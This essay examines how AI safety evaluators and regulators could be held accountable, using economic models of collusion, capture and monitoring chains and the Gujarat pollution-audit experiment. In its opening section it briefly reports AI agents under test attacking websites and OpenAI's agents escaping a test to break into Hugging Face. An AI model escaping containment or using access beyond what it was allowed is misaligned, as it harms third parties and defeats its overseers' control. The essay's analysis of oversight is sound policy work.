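# Holding AI safety regulators and auditors accountable for what their audits find

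## Who checks AI developers, and who checks the checkers

In an AI safety audit, an outside party examines an AI company or one of its models and reports what it finds. Such audits were a small specialty until 2026, when AI agents under test attacked business and government websites and the heads of the leading companies promised to let outsiders assess their models. In late September, President Trump unveiled a voluntary document in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), it was still unsettled who should pay these auditors, how much they may see and whom they report to.

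Auditors can be lenient, and so can the public agencies that oversee them. In older fields such as pollution control, finance and aviation, governments have tried to hold the checkers accountable for what they find and what they miss. Governments are only now having to decide whether to do the same for AI.

### Developer, auditor, regulator, overseer

The developer builds the model and decides what outsiders can access. According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has given outside testers early versions of its models, versions with fewer safeguards and, in several cases, access to the model's written reasoning.

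An auditor is a private or non-profit third party that examines a company against a standard and reports the results. Those who test AI models are usually called evaluators. METR, an American non-profit with fewer than fifty full-time staff, is among the best known. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed it in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to reconstruct what happened. METR told CNBC that it took no payment for the work.

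A regulator is a public body that sets or enforces safety rules for companies. The United States has no federal regulator for advanced AI, though bills in Congress would create one. The example here is therefore California, whose governor signed laws in September 2026 that set standards for independent verification organizations (AI auditors officially designated by the state) and create a register of auditors.

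An overseer is whoever checks the regulator or the auditor, whether a government, an audit office, a court or an oversight board. California's legislature is one, since it can question the state's officials, rewrite their instructions or cut their budget. The state also acts as an overseer when it decides which auditors to designate, so the same body can oversee others and be overseen.

### A report under pressure

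In a hypothetical case, an evaluator spends three weeks testing an unreleased model and has it try forty times to break into a copy of a hospital's computer network. The model succeeds six times without human help, and the evaluator calls this a dangerous capability in a draft report. The developer's staff object that the copy was easier to attack than a real hospital's network and that six out of forty is not many. They ask the evaluator to call the result "preliminary" and move the figure to an appendix. Nobody makes a threat, but the developer will choose who tests its next model, due in the spring, which gives the evaluator a reason to agree.

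The audit outcome is the evaluator's report plus any later evidence about whether the report was right. A missed finding is a violation or danger that the audit should have detected and reported but did not. If the evaluator leaves out the break-ins, or buries them where no reader would act on them, that is a missed finding. It is also collusion if the evaluator softened the finding for the developer's benefit on the understanding, paid or tacit, that the work would continue. An evaluator who ran too few attempts and saw no break-in would also have to explain a missed finding, but would not have colluded.

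The regulator can also be at fault. Suppose it receives the same result for two companies, but orders a start-up to delay its release and only sends a large developer a letter. If nothing about the risk explains the difference, this is selective enforcement, which means applying a rule more strictly to some companies than to others. Or suppose the regulator, under industry influence, adopts a rule that a model counts as dangerous only if it succeeds in half of its attempts. The evaluator can then report all six break-ins in full without triggering any action. If that threshold is bad for the public, the rule is an example of regulatory capture, which is policy or enforcement that departs from the public interest because of industry influence. Unlike collusion, which hides a particular finding, capture can make a whole class of findings irrelevant without anyone hiding anything.

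Evaluators do seem to feel pressure of this sort. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California Assembly member behind both auditor laws, says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Her account is second-hand, and she doesn't identify any report that was softened. A dispute at OpenAI is more concrete but harder to interpret. The company dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI rejected that account and cited its rules on sensitive information, CNBC reported.

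A developer can have good reasons to read a draft before publication, since companies have real secrets and a detailed account of a weakness can help an attacker. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote a private report for each of four companies, which could then approve what non-public evidence METR used. Financial Express' opinion column *Question mark over AI giants’ audits* argues that companies may correct facts, supply evidence and flag security risks, but that the evaluator should control its own conclusions and any material disagreement should stay on record. Evaluators want something similar. More than a hundred people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that calls for full editorial control and rules out any payment that depends on findings.

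In the hospital case, pointing out that the copied network lacked a standard defence is a correction, while moving the figure to an appendix is editing. Adding the word "preliminary" could be either, and a tacit deal would be hardest to detect in an ambiguous change like that.

### Answering for the procedure or for the result

An overseer who doubts an evaluator can hold it accountable for procedure by checking whether it ran the forty attempts it had promised, kept logs, used qualified staff and disclosed its ties to the developer. The overseer can do this the day after the audit ends, and the evaluator knows in advance what will count. But an evaluator can pass all these checks and still soften the wording of its findings. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that when audits are done only to satisfy a law, organisations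 tend to do the minimum and assessors find it harder to win support for deeper changes.

When auditors answer for results, the overseer judges whether a report was right by comparing it with later evidence, such as a repeat test or an actual attack. Good paperwork does not excuse a wrong report. However, luck has a large effect on whether an audit finds a danger. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in one in twenty attempts on average. An evaluator who runs forty independent attempts will see no successes with probability 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent. Roughly one honest audit in eight would therefore miss the danger, and an overseer who punished every miss would often be punishing bad luck. Bad luck is easier to distinguish from bad auditing over many audits. Twenty audits of this kind should produce two or three misses, and ten would be hard to explain by chance. But with few developers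 and few evaluators, such a record takes a long time to build up.

It is fair to hold an evaluator accountable for accurately reporting what a model did in a test, because someone else can repeat the test. Holding it accountable for a forecast of how the model will behave in the world demands more than the science can currently deliver. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is difficult to ensure that test results reveal much outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, added that evaluations are getting less accurate as the systems become more complex.

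A correct warning can prevent the harm that would have proved it right. If an evaluator warns of attacks on hospitals and the developer adds safeguards that prevent them, critics can call the evaluator alarmist. Later harm exposes missed findings much more readily than false alarms, so an evaluator held accountable only when harm occurs has a reason to overstate every danger, which would also make its findings inaccurate.

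### Answering to whom

Accountability also requires someone who can demand an explanation from the auditor and act on a bad one. Often that is whoever pays the auditor, because they can end the contract. AI developers have similar power even over evaluators they do not pay, because the evaluators need access to their models. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the AI Evaluator Forum's own standard for independence cannot deal with developers using future access as leverage over present evaluations. In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) writes that many of the Forum's twelve member organisations grew on charitable money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with close ties to the AI industry. Such ties create an opportunity for leniency, but they do not establish that any evaluator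 was lenient.

A court can compel documents and award damages, usually long after the harm. Legislatures and governments can abolish a checker or change its powers. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling platform exploded in the Gulf of Mexico and killed eleven workers. Investigators found that the Minerals Management Service, the federal agency that oversaw offshore drilling, had accepted meals, gifts and some illegal payments from the companies it regulated, and had rubber-stamped inspection reports. The Third Bit blog post *Regulatory Capture* (2026) recounts how the Obama administration abolished the agency and divided its work among three new ones.

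METR's president, Chris Painter, described the organisation as accountable to "the public and the public's well-being", Business Standard reports. That is more a statement of purpose than a way to hold METR to account. The public cannot dismiss METR's board or cancel its access. It can withdraw its trust, but only if it knows when a report was wrong. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, suggests that evaluators share their results so that other evaluators can judge the quality of the work.

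It matters a good deal whom an evaluator fears most. In the hospital case, a developer might punish the evaluator for keeping the six break-ins in the report, while a court might punish it for removing them.

### Industry influence on AI policy

There is not yet a long public record of AI audit outcomes that could be used to measure collusion. Researchers have studied the related question of how companies influence the people who make the rules.

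For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed experts from government, research and civil society in January and February 2024. They showed the interviewees a list they had drawn up of fifteen channels of influence and asked which ones mattered in AI policy. The list runs from lobbying, gifts and the revolving door (staff moving between companies and the bodies that check them) to subtler channels, such as officials deferring to people of high status. It also includes influence on private auditors, whose audits may be ineffective if a company develops a close relationship with them.

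In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies steer which problems and measurements officials take seriously. Lobbying and other direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academic research in 10, and control over information in 9. These counts of mentions show what informed people were worried about, but they can't be used to rank the channels by effect. The sample was also small and included nobody then working at a developer of general-purpose AI. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured.

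The interviewees said less about enforcement, since there were hardly any AI rules to enforce at the time. One did discuss racially targeted housing advertisements on Facebook, and said enforcers had failed to act for years because they neither understood what was happening nor had the capacity to apply the old rules. Outsiders would find it hard to tell that kind of ignorance from favouritism.

In his classic 1971 account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that established companies welcome strict rules that keep newcomers out. Thomas Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) applies this concern to AI, arguing that powerful companies could use safety rules to enrich themselves unjustly. A summary of the paper on Longterm Wiki, a reference site, lists barriers to smaller developers among the likely harms. Metcalf thinks AI is especially vulnerable because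 innovation is rapid, companies know far more than their regulators, and resources are concentrated in few hands. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites these reasons with approval. Safety rules are well suited to this kind of misuse because few people want to oppose them. For example, requiring ten outside audits before each release might protect the public, but it might mainly protect companies that can afford the audits from competition.

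*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), however, observes that technology companies have seldom lobbied in recent decades for rules that shut out competitors. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all, and only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition. One of the three thought developers were not yet trying to shut out competitors because they had still to commercialise their products, but developers have since done so, which weakens the argument.

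*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, which Birhane, Angius and colleagues presented in June 2026, is the most recent mapping of regulatory capture tactics. They sorted the tactics into 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. Some of the most frequent mechanisms involved companies disregarding existing laws or stretching their meaning, in areas such as privacy, copyright and antitrust. Including these mechanisms is useful because a company that ignores a rule without consequence has less need to rewrite it.

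The study's figures should be treated with caution. Of the 100 articles, 25 came from a collection the researchers had shared among themselves and 75 from a systematic search of Reuters coverage around three AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first group and 3 per cent of the second, so the result depended heavily on which articles were chosen. Two people read each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, and they settled their differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues state that the study does not quantify the extent of capture or establish its causes, and it is best read as a catalogue of mechanisms.

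### Why influence alone does not prove capture

A catalogue of regulatory capture mechanisms counts a private meeting as one, whatever came of it. Wei and colleagues use a stricter test, under which a policy shows capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence brought it about. Neither a bad policy that officials arrived at on their own nor a good rule won by lobbying would count. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed California's auditor laws, but under this test their endorsements are not evidence for or against capture until someone shows that the laws harm the public.

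Regulatory capture is hard to establish, partly because people disagree about what the public interest is. When asked what AI regulation should achieve, the interviewees gave 14 different goals. It is also hard to show why a regulator agrees with a company. The company may have persuaded it, the company may have been right, or the regulator may have already held that view. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has pointed out that a match between a rule and one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture.

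In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 public comments on 40 American federal proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as comments from businesses. This is evidence against the idea that companies capture agencies by burying them in technical material, because businesses' comments would then be full of references. It doesn't rule out other routes, since companies also lobby, testify and talk to the press, and citation counts don't show whether an agency changed its mind.

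In the hospital network example, suppose the regulator meets the developer three times and then raises its threshold, and the six break-ins no longer count. The meetings improved the rule if the developer's engineers showed that an ordinary hospital's defences would have stopped all six. If the regulator gave way without being shown any evidence, it may well have been captured. The log of meetings would be identical in both cases, so someone would have to run the forty attempts again with the ordinary defences switched on to see whether they stop the break-ins.

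## When it pays a regulator and a company to collude

Whether the evaluator in the hospital case keeps the six break-ins in its report depends partly on what the developer would give to have them removed and what the evaluator risks by agreeing. Economists have modelled this kind of bargain since the 1970s, mostly for factories, police officers and public utilities. They assume that people calculate their own interests, and they add conscience late or not at all. Their models therefore describe real officials poorly, but they show which quantities an overseer would have to change to make collusion a bad deal.

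### Three parties and a hidden finding

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) describes a hierarchy of three parties. The principal at the top wants work done properly but cannot watch it. The agent at the bottom does the work. The supervisor between them sees more than the principal does and reports to it. In AI safety, the principal would be an overseer such as a government, the supervisor a regulator or auditor, and the agent a developer.

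In Tirole's example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. An engineer counts the faulty parts in a sample and reports the number to the owner, who cannot judge quality in time to adjust anyone's pay. If the engineer and the worker can't make private deals, the owner can pay the engineer a flat wage, so that the engineer gains nothing by lying, and tie the worker's pay to the engineer's count. But if the worker can pay the engineer on the side, the two can agree on a low count, which raises the worker's pay without reducing the engineer's wage, and split the gain. Tirole shows that the reports then become worthless and the owner would do better not to hire an engineer. The result is this extreme because the owner never learns anything else about quality. If customers' complaints arrive later, for example, the owner can tie the engineer's pay to those.

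*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) applies the idea to a regulated monopoly, an agency that supervises it and a Congress that sets the company's terms. The company has either low or high costs, and Congress cannot tell which. To stop a low-cost company from posing as a high-cost one, Congress has to leave it some extra profit. The agency investigates and learns either the company's true costs or nothing. It can hide a finding but cannot invent one.

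If the agency discovers low costs and says so, the company loses its extra profit, so it will pay the agency to claim that it found nothing. The company won't pay for silence about high costs, because it then has no extra profit to protect. Congress can block the deal by paying the agency more for a finding than for reporting that it found nothing. The difference needed depends on how much the company stands to lose and how wasteful the favours are, since a dinner or an illegal payment usually costs the giver more than it is worth to the receiver. If a company has $50 million to protect and spends $2 for every $1 of benefit to the agency, it can offer favours worth at most $25 million to the agency, so an extra $25 million for a finding is enough.

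### The price of silence

Penalties can do the same work as rewards. Let G be the company's gain from a suppressed finding, q the chance that someone later exposes the suppression, and S what the supervisor then loses in income, licence and reputation. Silence costs the supervisor q × S on average, so it will refuse any smaller offer. The company will not pay more than G. A price that suits both exists when

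G > q × S.

In Ortner and Chassang's (2018) model in *Making Corruption Harder*, a monitor who loses the job if caught takes a bribe only if it exceeds the chance of detection times the wage.

Suppose the six break-ins would delay the developer's release at a cost of $50 million, and that 5 per cent of suppressed findings ever come out. Silence would then be unprofitable only if the evaluator had more than $1 billion to lose. A non-profit with a few dozen staff has far less than that. If everything it could lose, including future work, is worth $100 million, then q, the share of suppressed findings that come out, must reach 0.5.

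The condition is too pessimistic if exposure also hurts the developer. Ortner and Chassang assume that the evidence is gone by the time the collusion is exposed, so the company escapes. But an overseer can often test an AI model again. If exposure means the developer faces the delay anyway, it saves on average only the fraction 1 − q of its $50 million. Exposure in one case in three is then enough to deter collusion by the evaluator with $100 million to lose.

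An overseer may also care less about the bribe than about the conduct it conceals. Suppose skipping a safeguard saves the developer $25 million, while a report of it would cost $50 million. If the monitor's silence costs $25 million, the developer gains nothing by skipping the safeguard, although a developer that had already skipped it would still pay the bribe. With q at 5 per cent, removing the gain from skipping the safeguard requires an S of $500 million, compared with $1 billion to prevent the bribe itself. Scruples also help. Ortner and Chassang add to q × S a private cost of lying that varies between monitors.

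Very high penalties also fall on honest evaluators when the overseer cannot tell a suppressed finding from an honest miss. The honest evaluator that ran forty attempts in the earlier example overlooked a dangerous model about 13 per cent of the time. With S at $1 billion and q at 5 per cent, those misses would cost it over $6 million on average for each dangerous model it tested, which may well be more than its fee.

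### High pay that the supervisor can lose

Penalties do little to deter a supervisor who has nothing to lose. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed paying enforcers enough, and watching them closely enough, to make honesty attractive. They model a job that lasts two periods and work out the pay for the last period first. If an officer can expect a bribe of $50,000 in each period, with a 5 per cent chance of being caught and dismissed, the job must pay $1 million more in the last period than the officer could earn elsewhere. In the first period, dismissal already costs the officer that later $1 million, so, interest aside, no premium is needed. Most of the reward for honesty can therefore come at the end of a career, as a pension does.

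Such a job would be very attractive, and the government can recover the cost by charging an entrance fee. The fee works like a bond that the officer gets back on retiring with a clean record. The scheme's obvious weakness is that few people could afford a bond twenty times the size of the bribe.

The government also has to take the money away when misconduct is proven. Public employees in New Jersey must serve honourably to receive a public pension. According to the New Jersey Office of the State Comptroller's *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a major weakness in the retirement process let 21 members of the police and firefighters' pension system evade timely reviews of their service. The Office also found that the pension board's decision-making appeared inconsistent or illogical in some respects, even when the board had a member's full disciplinary history. If a board takes away only one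 pension in four after proven misconduct, S is a quarter of its value on paper.

### Paying for findings

Becker and Stigler's other method was to give enforcers a share of the victims' compensation. A supervisor who would earn $50 million by reporting a finding won't hide it for a smaller bribe. Game theorists who model AI regulators have compared bounties like this with pay that the government takes back from regulators if they miss a finding.

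Bounties and penalties also affect how hard a supervisor looks. Mookherjee and Png (1995), in *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, studied an inspector who monitors a factory's pollution, and found that a higher penalty for corruption may cause more pollution. This can happen if the inspector visits the factory because he hopes for a bribe. Suppose that hiding a violation is worth $50,000 to the factory, that the inspector expects to lose $10,000 in penalties by hiding it, and that the two split the remaining gain equally. The bribe is then $30,000 and the inspector clears $20,000, which justifies an inspection that takes $15,000 worth of effort. If the government raises the expected penalty to $30,000, the bribe rises to $40,000, but the inspector would clear only $10,000. He therefore doesn't inspect, and the factory pollutes without paying a fine or a bribe.

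Mookherjee and Png consider bribery an inefficient way to get inspectors to inspect, and think society should eliminate it. In this example, that would take an expected penalty above $50,000 and separate pay for the inspection itself, and raising the penalty by too little is dangerous.

A company can also pay a supervisor in advance not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes this from hiding a finding, and shows that the principal can ignore it if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. AI evaluations often don't meet that condition. Cutting the honest evaluator's forty attempts to ten would raise the chance of missing the dangerous model from 13 to 60 per cent. An evaluator that agrees to run only ten will probably have no finding to suppress and nothing a colleague could leak. Others would notice the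 collusion only if they checked how many attempts the evaluator ran.

*Corruption and Optimal Law Enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2001) distinguishes framing, in which an enforcer falsely reports an innocent party, from extortion, in which the enforcer demands money not to do so. Rewarding enforcers for reporting violations reduces bribery but encourages framing, so the best reward may be fairly low.

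The upper limit on the reward depends on how well the overseer can catch an invented finding. Suppose the developer again has $50 million at stake, and the evaluator's expected loss, q × S, is the same for an invented finding as for a suppressed one. To stop bribery, the reward plus q × S must reach $50 million. To stop invention, the reward must not exceed q × S. Both conditions can hold only if q × S is at least $25 million, so a reward can halve the expected penalty needed but can't replace it. With a 5 per cent chance of losing $100 million, q × S is $5 million. Stopping bribery would then take a $45 million reward, which would also make false accusations very profitable.

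Laffont and Tirole avoid this problem by assuming that the agency cannot fabricate evidence. Logs of repeatable test runs come close to meeting that assumption. An evaluator's impression that a model "seems deceptive" is much easier to fabricate, so a bounty for such impressions would be risky.

### Who monitors the monitor

All of these schemes depend on q, so they need someone to expose the collusion. If a second inspector checks the first, the first can offer the second a share of the bribe. A third inspector could check the second, but would be open to the same offer.

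*Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) analyzes when a chain of monitors, each checking the one before, can work. The first monitor decides whether to pay for an investigation of a suspect. If he doesn't investigate, he can still accuse the suspect or claim that he found nothing. If he makes an accusation, a second monitor examines it. If she calls it unfounded, a third examines her claim, and so on. Investigations sometimes miss real wrongdoing, and a monitor who catches the previous one can take a bribe to stay silent.

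To keep a monitor from selling his silence to the previous monitor, the reward for exposing the previous monitor must be at least as large as the penalty he would suffer. But a large reward tempts a monitor to accuse without investigating, and only a large penalty for false accusations deters him. The next monitor then needs an even larger reward for exposing him, so rewards must keep growing along the chain until they exceed any fixed budget. At that point honest investigation stops. The monitor one step earlier then has nobody to fear, so he stops investigating honestly too, and so on back to the first monitor. Strulovici concludes that "no one" guards the guardians if rewards are limited, neighbouring monitors can collude and nobody has ethical motives.

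This result is a poor forecast of how real chains of monitors behave. If an investigation costs a tenth of the largest possible reward and succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the proof guarantees reward growth of only about 2 per cent per link, so rewards could take more than a hundred links to exceed the budget. Real chains have three or four links, and few officials are corrupt because of what they expect to happen at the hundredth link. The assumption about ethics matters more. Strulovici himself concludes that institutions depend on ethical behaviour, and one monitor whom the others cannot bribe may be enough to keep those before her honest.

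The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed closing the chain of monitors into a circle, so that B monitors A, C monitors B, and A monitors C. Strulovici objects that monitors would then indirectly control their own monitors, which invites collusion. The suggestion that AI evaluators judge the quality of one another's work has the same weakness if a few organisations take turns.

### Planted faults and secret incentives

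In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2012) proposes a contract meant to hold a monitor accountable without adding another monitor to watch it. The principal occasionally and secretly asks the worker to misbehave, and pays the monitor for catching it. The monitor cannot tell planted misconduct from real misconduct, so it has to look for both.

Planted faults can raise q a great deal. Suppose half of the dangers an evaluator finds are planted, and the overseer always notices when the evaluator fails to report a planted one. Real suppressed findings are still exposed only 5 per cent of the time. Since the evaluator can't tell which dangers are planted, the chance of exposure, q, is 0.525 for any danger it hides, just enough to deter an evaluator with $100 million to lose.

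Strulovici points out that the method fails if the principal colludes with the party under watch. The worker can also undermine it by telling the monitor which misconduct the principal ordered. This is a practical obstacle with AI, because an overseer would need a copy of the developer's model that it could alter to plant a dangerous capability. A developer that supplied the copy and later recognised it could advise the evaluator to report the planted capability and leave out its other findings.

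Ortner and Chassang leave the company's conduct alone and keep the supervisor's incentives secret. Consider again the developer that saves $25 million by skipping a safeguard and loses $50 million if an evaluator reports it, with q at 5 per cent. If every evaluator has the same amount to lose, that amount must be $500 million to make skipping the safeguard unprofitable. Suppose instead that half have $500 million to lose and half have nothing, and the developer can't tell them apart. A bribe of $25 million works on all of them but uses up the whole saving. A token bribe works only on those with nothing to lose, so the developer has an even chance of losing $50 million. That is an expected loss of $25 million, which also cancels the saving. Skipping the safeguard is therefore unprofitable even though evaluators have an average of only $250 million to lose. With the best possible distribution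 of amounts, that average falls to about $153 million.

A New York City police operation called Ampscam had a similar effect. Officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them to pass poor work. Contractors could no longer be sure that offering a small bribe was safe.

The large savings come from a version of the model in which all supervisors are equally scrupulous. When their scruples differ, companies are already unsure whom they can bribe, and more uncertainty can make matters worse. Reducing scrutiny of some supervisors may encourage bribery more than increasing scrutiny of others deters it. The scheme also fails if supervisors can prove to companies what their incentives are. Ortner and Chassang suggest varying how closely the overseer checks supervisors rather than their pay, because unequal pay seems unfair and an honest supervisor loses little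 from extra checks.

They also show how an overseer that already varies its checks could learn whether to vary them more. The total number of reported violations is a bad guide because it can fall either when companies behave better or when more supervisors keep quiet. The overseer should compare supervisors under different degrees of scrutiny to work out whether a small shift in the checks, at the same total cost, would produce more reports if companies behaved as before. If it would, the shift reduces violations.

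### Jobs and access instead of money

Companies rarely offer regulators cash. Laffont and Tirole consider the hope of a later job in the industry more common than bribes, and they also list friendships and a company's willingness to hold back public criticism of an agency. They quote J. Ronald Fox, a former assistant secretary of defense, on military procurement officers who might damage a second career by taking "too strong a hand" with contractors.

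A job can make collusion worthwhile when cash would not, because its value to the official (V) can be far greater than its cost to the company (C). Collusion is worthwhile if V exceeds q × S and C is less than G. With cash, V equals C, so the two requirements reduce to the original condition. But a company that needs to hire a safety expert anyway gives up very little by choosing the official who was lenient. Suppose the job is worth $600,000 to that official and costs the company an extra $20,000. A company with only $50,000 at stake can then win over an official whose q × S is $500,000, ten times what it could have offered in cash.

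Exposure is also less likely, since a job offer two years later doesn't prove there was a deal. But the official has to rely on an unwritten promise. If only one lenient official in four gets such a job, the expected value of the $600,000 falls to $150,000 and the deal fails. Tirole argues that long relationships help to enforce such bargains, and sees this as one reason organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants around.

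The prospect of continued access can lead an evaluator to soften a report even if the company promises nothing. Suppose that future access is worth $30 million to the evaluator, and that an unwelcome report would lower its chance of another invitation from 90 to 40 per cent. An honest report then has an expected cost of $15 million. Suppose also that the evaluator would lose $100 million if it were caught softening the report, and that the chance of this is 5 per cent. Softening then has an expected cost of only $5 million, so the evaluator gains by it unless the chance of exposure rises above 15 per cent.

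Withdrawing access is a form of retaliation, which Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) study more generally in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*. If a government intervenes only when someone has informed on a company, the company can infer that someone talked and punish the likely informant. The government has to make its response less revealing, for instance by also inspecting companies that no one has informed on. That could protect an employee who passes on a warning, but it does little for an evaluator whose signed report the developer reads.

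### Honest with one company, lenient with another

The same official can be honest with one company and corrupt with another. Suppose that q × S is $20 million, and that a finding would cost a large developer $50 million and a start-up $5 million. The official reports the start-up and hides the large developer's finding. This selective enforcement requires no hostility towards start-ups, because the official reports the start-up only when it can't offer enough. Anyone who compared the two companies' public records would conclude that the large developer was safer, and an overseer who reviewed only the start-up's file would find honest work.

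A small company may have as much at stake in an audit as a large one. A single finding might put a start-up with one product out of business. If it lacks the cash for a bribe, it could offer the regulator shares or a job instead.

Pressure from a company's opponents may not offset the company's influence over its regulator. In one version of Laffont and Tirole's model, residents harmed by a company's pollution can also reward the agency for silence, because a poorly informed Congress orders less production, which means less pollution. The company and the residents then both benefit from keeping Congress uninformed, and better-organised residents raise the company's profit. This holds only if the government can't close the plant. If it can, better-organised residents may well hurt the company.

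Laffont and Tirole's remedy is to reduce what the company has at stake. If a dangerous finding led to a delay that cost the developer $10 million instead of $50 million, a one-in-ten chance of exposure, rather than one in two, would be enough to deter an evaluator with $100 million to lose. But the developer would also have less reason to make its model safe, just as the monopoly in Laffont and Tirole's analysis has less incentive to cut its costs.

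An overseer can instead leave the stakes unchanged and check more often where they are high. Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat raised q, the chance that a suppressed finding is exposed, by re-measuring a sample of pollution auditors' readings. If each evaluator has $100 million to lose, the overseer needs to expose 5 per cent of suppressed findings about the start-up and 50 per cent of those about the large developer. Re-testing both companies' models at the same rate would let the large developer, but not the start-up, buy an evaluator's silence.

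## Who chooses and pays the auditor

In most markets for audits, the audited company picks the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to renew the contract. The company can hire an auditor who is unlikely to find much and replace one who finds too much, so it may never need to bribe anyone. The best evidence on how far this arrangement distorts reports comes from Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment there in which about half of the factories in the sample no longer chose or paid their auditors.

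### Leniency without a bribe

Reports can mislead even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a developer privately commissions three of the forty-attempt evaluations described earlier, each with a 13 per cent chance of missing the danger, and publishes only the most favourable. The chance that at least one misses it is 34 per cent, and with five evaluations it is about 50 per cent. Requiring developers to disclose every evaluation would largely prevent this, because few readers would trust one clean report published alongside four that found the danger.

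Evaluators also differ in their methods. One may count only the break-ins a model managed without hints, while another also counts those that took a hint. Both conventions are defensible, but a developer that wants fewer findings will hire the first evaluator. Over the years that evaluator gets more work and the other may close, so the average report becomes more lenient even though neither evaluator has changed its method.

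A lenient report can also attract new clients who hope for the same treatment. If clients care only about the result, none of them wants to pay for careful measurement, and auditors who skip it can charge less.

Max Bazerman and his co-authors, whose work Duflo and colleagues cite, suggest that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If that were true of all auditors, changing who pays them would achieve little.

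### The experiment in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. Each plant in the category the researchers studied hired a private audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution board. The safeguards were strict on paper. The board had to recertify audit teams every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification.

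In practice, a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. Plants that disclosed what they paid reported an average of 24,000 rupees. A proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements. The board considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

The researchers worked with the board and included all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat in the experiment, most of them textile factories. They randomly put 233 plants in a treatment group for 2009 and 2010. The researchers assigned auditors to these plants at random, so the plants no longer chose their own. A central fund paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the cost of an average audit and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made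 unannounced visits, called backchecks, to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

In the second year the fee also depended on accuracy, as measured by the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges repeated measurements at some of these plants too, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare both groups' reports with independent readings.

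The ordinary audits were badly wrong. For particulates, the fine dust in chimney gases, auditors reported 73 per cent of plants at between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit and only 7 per cent above it. In the backchecks, 19 per cent of plants were in that band and 59 per cent were above the limit. The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, perhaps because writing down a reading just under the limit is cheaper than taking a real measurement. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of ordinary audit readings falsely showed compliance. That figure may not be exact for the state as a whole, because the researchers chose the ordinary plants for backchecks partly to cover auditors who worked in both groups.

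Auditors in the treatment group were about 80 per cent less likely to report compliance falsely, a fall of 23 percentage points. But some false reporting continued, as 39 per cent of these auditors' particulate readings were just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the backchecks.

Nine audit firms worked in both the treatment and control groups in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading complied with the limit at a plant assigned to it than at a plant that had hired it, so better auditors joining the treatment group can't explain the result. This is also evidence that auditors can be impartial, at least when they spend only three days a year at a plant. An evaluator who works beside a developer's staff for months may find it harder to be impartial.

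### Cleaner factories

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose.

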